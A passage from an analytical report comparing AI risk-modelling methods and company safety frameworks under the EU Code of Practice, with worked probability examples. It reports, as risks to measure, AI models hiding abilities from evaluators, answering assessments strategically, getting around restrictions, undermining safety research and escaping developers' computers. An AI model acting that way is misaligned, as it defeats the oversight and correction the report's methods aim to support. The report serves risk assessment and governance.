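In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder or mislead the attackers. The team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. In the earlier example, a range from 50 to 300 gangs with a best guess of 100 gave a mean of 125. If a simulated expert raised the best guess to 110 but narrowed the range to 90–130, the mean would fall to 110. The apparent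 fall in risk may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts set their ranges than to any effect of AI.

The team could compare human and simulated experts on the one risk model that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same pattern holds in the other eight risk models, they understate the danger. A company could also get a lower risk estimate just by replacing its human experts with simulated ones.

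Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, and they leave out improvements in defences. They suggest that analysts could account for safeguards by including the probability that an attacker gets round them. In the worked example, a 25% probability would cut the added harm from about €24.6 million a year to roughly €6 million. A company would need an adjustment like this because, under the Code, it decides whether a risk is acceptable after adding safeguards.

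The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but thinks they are useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. This creates a difficulty for Measure 3.3, because the method is at the forefront of research by most readings of that term, yet its developers do not yet trust its figures for the kind of decision a signatory has to make.

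### The probability of crossing a threshold

A company deciding whether to release an AI model may care less about average harm than about whether the harm will exceed what it is prepared to accept. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that it will. They argue that companies' current cyber thresholds depend too much on yes-or-no cut-offs.

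One proposed method starts from a written threshold. Analysts divide it into elements, and the elements into measurable variables, such as the quality of the messages an AI model writes or how well filters catch them. Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states, and arrows show which nodes affect which. The analysts then estimate the probabilities from benchmarks, adversarial tests, reports on real attacks and expert judgement. The last node gives the probability of each risk level, for example low, medium, high or intolerable.

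Suppose that a company sets its limit at €20 million of added harm to hospitals per year, and that two things decide whether the AI model crosses it. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI model is good at finding software flaws and a 50% chance that hospitals' backups are weak. It estimates the probability of crossing the limit as follows (all figures invented):

| | Weak backups | Strong backups |
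|---|---|---|
| AI model good at finding flaws | 70% | 20% |
| AI model poor at finding flaws | 10% | 2% |

If the two are independent, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 29%. If new tests show that the AI model is good at finding flaws, the probability rises to 45%. If hospitals then make sure that their backups are strong, it falls to 20%. The company can also reason backwards from the harm. If the harm had crossed the limit, there would be a 92% chance that the AI model was good at finding flaws, so that is the ability to watch most closely.

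The method combines expert opinion with data by treating an expert's view as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose analysts count an expert's estimate of 30% as ten observations, three of them successes. If 40 real trials then produce 24 successes, the combined estimate is 27 out of 50, or 54%. The expert's view has less influence as evidence accumulates.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020. The experiment is useful evidence for a node on how convincing the messages are. The increase in attacks is weaker evidence of AI's effect, because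 the comparison starts before generative AI was in wide use and much else changed in those five years. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase sales.

The paper presents its case study as an illustration and does not propose a definitive threshold. The method cannot decide what the limit should be, which the paper regards as a question for society. The network will go out of date unless someone keeps supplying new evidence and reviewing its structure. Analysts often give each node only two states, success and failure, which leaves out partial success. The paper also concedes that there may be too little data to fill in a complex network well enough to draw meaningful conclusions about a threshold.

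Jackson and colleagues describe two more technical limits in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow quickly. A node that depends on ten others, each with two states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

This method and SaferAI's are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as a Bayesian network, which includes parts of fault and event trees. But they estimate only the probabilities they need to calculate the chance of a complete attack, so their network can't support every kind of reasoning from effects back to causes. The Berkeley method gives analysts more ways to question the result but requires more estimates. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk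 Modeling* still compared these two as the leading proposals.

### A systematic search for hazards

Both methods depend on someone choosing the right scenarios or thresholds at the start. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, focus on that choice. They prefer breadth to depth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of nuclear and aerospace engineering.

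Assessors search for hazards using a classification with four main categories: what the AI model can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. Assessors take one item at a time, such as knowledge of cybersecurity, and ask what harm would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm both from dangerous things the AI model does well and from useful things it does badly. They also look at items in pairs because, for example, knowledge of hospital software may matter little until the AI model has internet access.

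For each hazard, the assessors trace the pathway forwards from the AI model to the harm, and backwards from the harm to what would make it possible. They also note how the harm could grow along the way. In one of the researchers' examples, an AI model makes biased medical diagnoses. The errors accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar AI models with the same bias, and doctors adapt their work to the system, until the health of whole groups suffers. A calculation that begins with the number of attackers could not model this example, because it involves no attackers.

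The assessors express likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which may cover a factor of ten, and document their evidence and assumptions at every step. Murray and colleagues describe the underlying formula as the product of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. If these were 50%, 10% and 5%, the result would be 0.25%, which falls in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A workbook then collects the bands into a report card for the AI model.

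Bands are easier to defend than precise figures when there is little evidence, but they can hide changes that matter. If one severity band ran from €10 million to €100 million, the rise from €10 million to €34.6 million in the worked example would not show up. The method is therefore better suited to identifying which risks deserve attention than to measuring how much a new AI model adds to one of them.

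Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their analysis of any single pathway may be less detailed than a specialised method would allow. They do not claim their list of hazards is complete. Its most specific entries are examples, and assessors must add their own for each AI model. Combinations of three or more items are too numerous to check one by one. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Still, a company could use this search to choose its scenarios and then analyse the most serious ones with one of the other methods. This would also help it explain, if the AI Office asked, why it had modelled some pathways and not others.

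### Biological attacks and loss of control

The published methods have had much less testing outside cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues believe their method can also model the Code's other three mandatory risks, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. In late 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that public examples of risk scenarios tended to focus on one domain, such as cyber-attacks or biological threats, and usually did not cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

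On biological risk, Murray and colleagues point to work by Luca Righetti, who estimated in 2025 how hypothetical test results would change the probability of a disaster. One such question is how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous pathogen. This work tries to get from a test result to a risk, but it starts from hypothetical results, whereas the cyber study used the scores of existing AI models for one of its levels.

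Analysts also have fewer past events to learn from. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack were as high as 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years. Thirty years without one would therefore let analysts rule out yearly probabilities well above 10%, but they could not distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. For a disaster costing €1 trillion, those two probabilities imply an expected harm of €10 billion and €100 million a year, respectively. Analysts must rely on experts instead, and Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI.

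Work on loss of control is at an even earlier stage. In their survey of related research, Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Chin that maps pathways to catastrophe, including loss of control, in words. They also describe proposals for assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case, including one for AI models that scheme against their developers. Neither approach produces estimates of yearly harm like those in the cyber study. The safety-case approach also requires great confidence in every claim, because an argument that rests on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, is only about 90% certain.

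The scenario-based method is hard to apply here because it measures uplift against a world without AI, where no AI model can escape control. Since the baseline risk is zero, analysts cannot say that the risk has doubled or tripled. They have to estimate its absolute size without past cases to work from. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues describe the same problem for attacks that do not yet occur, and distinguish it from estimating a change in an existing risk.

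The evidence from tests is also less reliable. An AI model that hid its abilities from evaluators would lower every estimate that depends on those tests, whichever risk analysts were modelling. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if analysts included it in their networks. Hiding abilities is a source of measurement error for both cyber-attacks and loss of control, but for loss of control it is also part of the risk that analysts are trying to estimate.

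## Why the methods cannot yet be ranked

The Code's wording allows several methods to be at the forefront, but deciding which ones are requires comparing the candidates, and researchers have no agreed way to do this. They can identify weaknesses in each published method, but they can't yet show that a method with one weakness gives better answers than a method with another.

### The workshop of 22 experts

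The best evidence of what people in the field think is a September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Jackson and colleagues organise the open questions and do not try to answer them.

The participants came close to agreeing that the field needs several risk models rather than one. Different decisions call for different models, and comparing models shows which conclusions depend on a particular set of assumptions. If a pathway calculation and a Bayesian network both put the yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals near 5%, that figure probably doesn't depend much on the choice of method. But if one gives 1% and the other 20%, analysts can look for the assumption that causes the difference. Participants also broadly agreed that evaluators should design tests for particular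 risk scenarios, and that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates.

Most of the questions a ranking would depend on remained open. There is no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare. Participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are poor, because a detailed risk model can be very sensitive to figures that are little more than guesses. They also did not settle which validation standards would be both achievable and sufficient.

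The paper's co-authors include developers of all three methods described in the previous section. They had more reason than anyone to rank one method first and did not, which is fairly strong evidence that none is clearly best. It is weaker evidence of what the wider field thinks, since 22 people at one event may not be representative and the paper combines their discussion with its authors' later analysis. Ziosi and colleagues also find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, though the two papers share at least one author.

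### Disasters that have not happened

Insurers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but AI risk modellers have no such records for the disasters that concern them most. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, yet these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes.

Some argue that risk modelling should equip people to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, which doesn't require perfect prediction. This is a good reason to use risk models before they are fully validated, but it helps less with ranking them. An official would need to know which method leads to better decisions, and that is about as hard to observe as which method gives better probabilities.

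Ordinary cyber-attacks are common enough to allow some checking of risk models against data. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent yearly figures show no effect, this is significant evidence against it. However, their own cyber estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defences don't improve. A company could therefore attribute flat damage figures to good safeguards or better defences and keep its risk model unchanged. The figures are also unreliable, because victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, attackers mostly publicise their successes, and sources differ widely on the damage. As criminals use AI more routinely, analysts will also find it harder to establish what attacks would have looked like without it.

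In 2026, AI companies disclosed safety incidents involving their own models, and the Commission has questioned two of the companies. Such incidents are most useful for testing risk models that treat a step towards harm as nearly impossible. Suppose one risk model gives a 1% yearly chance that an AI agent gets around its restrictions and another gives 50%. If an agent does so within the year, the event favours the second risk model by 50 to 1. The event is much weaker evidence about the later steps, from a breach of restrictions to large-scale harm.

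Incident reports also rarely give a rate. Ten incidents in a thousand runs of an AI model suggest a very different risk from ten in a billion, so analysts need to know the total number of runs. A company that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a careless competitor. Jackson and colleagues add that records often lack detail on what the AI system did, and that its contribution is hard to separate from that of the people involved. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues considered AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. They also warned that past incidents may be a poor guide to how a new AI model behaves. The disclosures since then have made reports somewhat less scarce but have not reduced this second problem.

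### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attackers have a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it is 0.5. The second figure is 16 times the first, even though the estimate for each step is the same. Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too.

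Dependence can also lower the total. If a gang has two ways into a hospital's network, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they work or fail together. A company that treats everything as independent may therefore overstate or understate the risk.

Analysts could estimate how strongly each pair of parameters is related, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that each relationship may add new figures so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose, and they take this as a reason to keep risk models small.

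Murray and colleagues avoid much of the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed, given that the attackers have completed the previous one. Since an attack fails if any step fails, multiplying these probabilities gives the right overall probability of success whether or not the steps are related. In the five-step example, an expert might give the first step a 50% chance and each later step 80%, because attackers who have got that far are probably skilled. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%.

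This is a good reply where steps form a chain, provided that experts answer the question as asked. That can be difficult because attackers may use the same tactic several times, for example to move from one part of a network to another, and the experts must combine these uses into one probability in their heads. Conditional questions about steps also leave out links between the larger factors, such as the number of gangs and their chance of success. A Bayesian network can include a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, but only if the analysts know what it is.

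### Pathways outside the risk model

Every team models only some of the ways harm could happen. Several participants in the workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, but safety decisions usually need an upper bound. Suppose a company's limit is €20 million of added harm a year, and the scenarios it has modelled add up to €15 million. The company has not shown that its AI model is within the limit, because the scenarios it left out could add another €10 million. If the modelled scenarios came to €25 million, the total would exceed the limit whatever the other scenarios added. An incomplete risk model can thus support a decision to hold back an AI model more easily than a decision to release it.

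The total may not even be a lower bound. The assumptions that attackers have full access and that defences do not change both raise the estimates. The total could therefore be too high for the scenarios it covers while leaving out others, and nobody knows which error is larger.

A standard statistical way to allow for missing pathways is to add a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm occurs by a route outside the risk model. In the fault tree described earlier, a gang had a 52% chance of entering the network through a software flaw or with a stolen password. A 10% chance of getting in some other way would raise this to 1 − (0.48 × 0.9), or about 57%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such a term is important but set it to zero in their first version for simplicity. The calculation is easy, but there is little evidence on whether the leak should be 1%, 10% or 40%.

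A systematic search for hazards, such as the one Wisakanto's team proposes, reduces the number of overlooked pathways to harm, but it can't show when a company has found enough of them. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They consider coverage partial even for cyber-attacks and think it is harder still to achieve for loss of control.

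There are also few test results to put into a risk model for loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks according to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They found no questions that tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This is unsurprising, since most of the questions came from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and social bias, and companies may have better tests of their own. But an outside group that relied on these benchmarks would have no data on several of the abilities that matter most.

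### Which experts to ask

Where data are missing, analysts turn to experts, and the result depends on whom they ask. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 AI risk specialists, cites research showing that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. It adds that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

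Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes this pattern in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The groups came closest on catastrophes from natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists. This may be because both groups could draw on a long history of natural epidemics.

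More recent surveys on AI and biology found less of a gap between experts and forecasters. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The forecasters' answers were similar. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a separate risk model of lone attackers and estimated that AI could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% under certain assumptions. Its six specialist reviewers and five superforecasters also gave similar median estimates.

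Similar medians can hide wide disagreement among individuals. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a figure 200 times as high. A company that picked a panel of five from these people could get almost any result within that range.

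The same respondents also predicted the outcome of a laboratory experiment, which gives a rare chance to compare their forecasts with actual results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. The table compares the median forecasts of the share who would complete all three core tasks with the actual shares.

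| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closer to both results. But a risk model of uplift also needs the ratio between the two columns, and the virologists came closer to that. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The experiment found no statistically significant effect, but only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, too few to rule out a doubling. Parry and colleagues also caution that their samples of forecasters were small. Superforecasters still had the lowest medians in more than 75% of the resampling checks, but the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

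The respondents who forecast the experiment best did not agree much more than the others about the larger risk. Among the 15 most accurate, the middle half of the estimates for a large outbreak ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold difference. Estimates converged more after respondents learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is encouraging for structured discussion among experts, although people can also converge on a wrong answer.

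Experts' errors also have no simple correction, because experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In the laboratory experiment, they expected AI to help more than it did. In the earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, most participants thought AI would not match top virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A risk model needs estimates of both test performance and practical help.

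### AI models as experts

AI-simulated experts would make risk modelling much cheaper, and the evidence for them has improved. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts predict how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panels knew the other agents' scores but not the one they had to predict. For the two leading AI models in the study, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average score.

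The simulated panels also compared well with human panels. Two human panels had estimated how likely criminals with AI help were to develop malicious software, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A simulated panel running on GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5 points, and one running on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same human panel by 12.8.

These results show less about risk estimation than the correlations suggest. The benchmark predictions were accurate mainly because the simulated experts knew which AI agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared. They reasonably see this as a sign that the panels use relevant evidence, but knowing how capable a named AI agent is differs from knowing how often criminals succeed. It is also unclear how far the AI models' general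 forecasting skill carries over to risk estimation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that the best AI models approach superforecasters' accuracy on the ForecastBench benchmark. But Jackson and colleagues point out that such benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

The comparison was less favourable in Murray and colleagues' cyber study, because the simulated experts estimated much less added risk than the human experts did. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI model would give attackers less uplift than a weaker one, which makes little sense when the more capable model can do everything the weaker one can. Human experts can be erratic too. One in the study apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate a third its size, and another gave the same answer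 for every level of AI capability.

Some of the gap may come from badly worded questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. Asked about the size of payments, most of the simulated experts misread the question and started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, instead of $550,000. With a clearer question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. An advantage of simulated experts is that analysts can read their reasoning, find a mistake and rerun the panel cheaply. Mario Fritz co-wrote both studies, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

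A panel of simulated experts is also less varied than it looks. Different simulated experts running on the same AI model gave initial answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. The same simulated expert running on two different AI models gave answers 4.8 points apart, and discussion barely changed that. Five simulated experts on one AI model are therefore more like one expert than five, and their agreement is a poor measure of certainty.

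Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity. A company might use one AI model to judge the danger of another with a similar design and training, so that both share the same blind spots. An AI model that recognised the purpose of the questions might also answer them strategically. They want more validation and human oversight before companies use simulated experts, but they don't conclude that companies should exclude them.

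### Good for one decision, poor for another

Even with better evidence, a single ranking might make little sense, because how good a risk model is depends on what it is used for. Suppose a company is considering three safeguards against attacks on hospitals: blocking searches for software flaws, checking customers' identities, and limiting requests per account. One risk model estimates that the added harm without safeguards would be €10 million a year and that the three measures would reduce it by 50%, 30% and 10%. Another estimates the harm at €100 million a year and the reductions at 60%, 25% and 5%.

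Both risk models identify the same safeguard as the one to introduce first, so either would do for that decision. But they give opposite answers on whether to release the AI model if the limit is €20 million of harm. The first puts harm within the limit with no safeguards, while the second puts it at €40 million even after the most effective measure. This difference between comparing safeguards and estimating total harm is why Murray and colleagues recommend their figures only for relative comparisons.

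Conversely, a risk model designed to show whether an AI model has crossed a threshold may combine many attack steps into a few variables. It could get the overall probability right and still be of little use for deciding which step to block. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that using a single risk model for every question could cause systematic distortions, and that decisions about thresholds may need cautious, upper-bound estimates that decisions about priorities do not need.

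Measure 3.3 does not specify a purpose for risk modelling, but under the Code the results are used both to estimate risk and to help decide whether it is acceptable. Showing that a method works well for choosing safeguards is therefore not enough to show that it meets the standard. For the release decision, it probably matters most that a method rarely underestimates the risk. This is especially hard to show because of the gaps in coverage and the difficulty of modelling rare disasters.

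### Partial tests

Researchers can test some properties of a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. The table sets out four such tests.

| Test | What analysts do | What passing would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs within plausible limits | The conclusion survives errors in those inputs | Whether the structure is right |
| Back-testing | Compare earlier predictions with what happened | The method worked for events of that kind and size | Rare disasters and new kinds of attack |
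| Validating parts | Measure one step in an experiment | The estimate for that step was about right | The other steps and how they combine |
| Agreement between risk models | Compare results from different methods | The conclusion doesn't depend on one method's assumptions | Errors that the methods share |

Sensitivity analysis is the easiest to carry out because it needs no new data. Murray and colleagues found that their four main factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total harm, so better evidence on any one of them would leave much of that uncertainty in place. An analyst can also check whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If the order changes, the company has a weak basis for choosing safeguards.

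An experiment on a single step gives stronger evidence, but it can go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts from the laboratory experiment and found that the AI models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A company that had lowered its estimate of biological risk because of the original result would now have to reconsider that estimate, even though the experiment was sound.

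Agreement between risk models is persuasive only if the teams worked independently. Two teams that use the same benchmarks and few experts may make the same mistakes. Weather forecasters combine several models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while AI risk modellers have no comparable record on which to base the weights, so they would still have to solve the ranking problem to combine their results this way.

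Failing one of these tests is often more informative than passing it. If a risk model shows the danger falling when an AI model gains new abilities and loses none, or if its conclusion reverses after a small change to a guessed figure, the AI Office has grounds to question it without knowing which rival method is best. The Office could exclude some poor methods this way and still be unable to rank the rest.

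## What AI companies do and publish

Research does not show which method is best, so what companies do matters more. Under the Code, a method is best practice if providers accept it as the best, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice. But people outside the AI Office have to rely mostly on documents that the companies chose to publish to find out what providers accept.

### Public summaries and private reports

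Signatories give their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires them to publish summaries only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of the Framework it keeps under the Code. If a summary contains no risk model, the public can't tell whether the company sent one to the AI Office or never built one.

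A company may have a safety policy that it does not publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published policy. Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, is not on the list but may still have a Framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found no public framework at the Chinese developer Z.ai, but recorded that the company has a written policy of notifying a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk.

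Companies admit in a few places that a method is unfinished. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the Code's four mandatory risks, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to harmful manipulation. So in May 2026 it had no mature method for that risk, regardless of what it had sent to the AI Office. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many such risks better than testing before release. That may be right about safeguards, but risk modelling is still needed. A company can describe how an influence campaign would work even without a good test for it.

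Readers also have to piece together what one company does from several documents. OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate framework for California's law, periodic Risk Reports, and, for each new AI model, a system card that describes the model and its test results.

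### From pathways to a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the clearest about where it uses pathways to harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways an AI model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. That set becomes a "Critical Capability Level". For cyber-attacks, a model reaches the level if it gives attackers enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition gives no figure for this harm, although expected harm is a quantity.

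Before releasing a new model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with alert thresholds, which it sets to give warning before a model reaches a capability level. If the model reaches no level, the company deems the risk acceptable. The company therefore does most of its risk modelling when it sets the levels, and decides most individual cases using model evaluations. In the invented hospital example, a score of 40 against an alert threshold of 60 could end the assessment without anyone rechecking the hospitals' backups. This saves work as long as the levels are right, but a level that assumed good backups would be too lenient if hospitals let them deteriorate.

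If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google DeepMind considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models already offer. It also writes a safety case. Considering rivals' models makes sense when estimating how much risk one release adds. But if every company treats the risk from its rivals' models as already present, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

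OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. A model is in the second cyber tier if it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The reference to bottlenecks suggests that OpenAI did some risk modelling before defining the tier, but the summary doesn't identify the bottlenecks or explain how the company found them.

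OpenAI runs tests with performance levels set in advance to place a model in a tier. A low score can rule a tier out, but a high score shows only that the model may have reached it. OpenAI then considers outside evaluations and expert attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is cautious, and it means a tier doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm.

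xAI, another signatory, relied more directly on scores in its August 2025 framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI linked deployment to thresholds on benchmarks and could restrict some functions to trusted users. But xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, and it did not define how it makes the decision. A reader could therefore know a model's score and the threshold and still be unable to predict whether xAI would release it.

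Anthropic has moved furthest from thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy defined capability levels with required safeguards, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps these reports and has rules on their contents, redactions and external review.

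Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually explicit risk model for misalignment, which roughly means an AI model acting in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm, such as undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code to help future models, and escaping from the company's computers. It then divides the risk according to whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it would show up. The risk in each part is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

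This has the same structure as the quantitative methods that researchers have proposed, but in its main claims Anthropic describes the factors with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which are hard to multiply. If one reader takes "low" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 1%, the first will multiply two low factors to get 1% and the second will get 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. Mowshowitz accepts the equations as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure their inputs.

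The overall ratings have the same weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, where the risk was given as "low" although the main text had "very low".

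| | Pathways to harm | From tests to a judgement | Probabilities | Why the method is state of the art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Refers to risk scenarios; publishes capability tiers | Test levels fixed in advance, then a holistic judgement | Reports estimating them for three risks; prints none | Commits to the standard but does not compare methods |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Derives capability levels from paths to harm; publishes the levels | Early-warning tests, then a review of safeguards if a model reaches a level | None | No argument |
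| Anthropic (policy and August 2026 Risk Report) | Publishes eight pathways for misalignment | A chain of claims resting on tests, monitoring and staff judgement | Names the factors but rates them in words | Offers its policy as an example for others |

OpenAI comes closest to addressing the last column, because it commits to keeping its Framework state of the art. Its legal department, working with other teams, oversees decisions about which updates this requires. OpenAI's factors for the yearly review include changes in law, new safeguards and new industry best practices, but do not mention better methods of risk modelling. Lawyers can interpret the Code, but they would need technical help to judge whether a Bayesian network is better than a fault tree. None of this shows a breach, because companies have to explain their choice of method only to the AI Office.

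### One assessment, step by step

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. One section deals with the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causes a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The worry is that research could speed up, in AI or in a field such as biology, faster than people can manage the dangers. METR reviewed the section with access to unpublished material. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

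1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe by this route is therefore very low.

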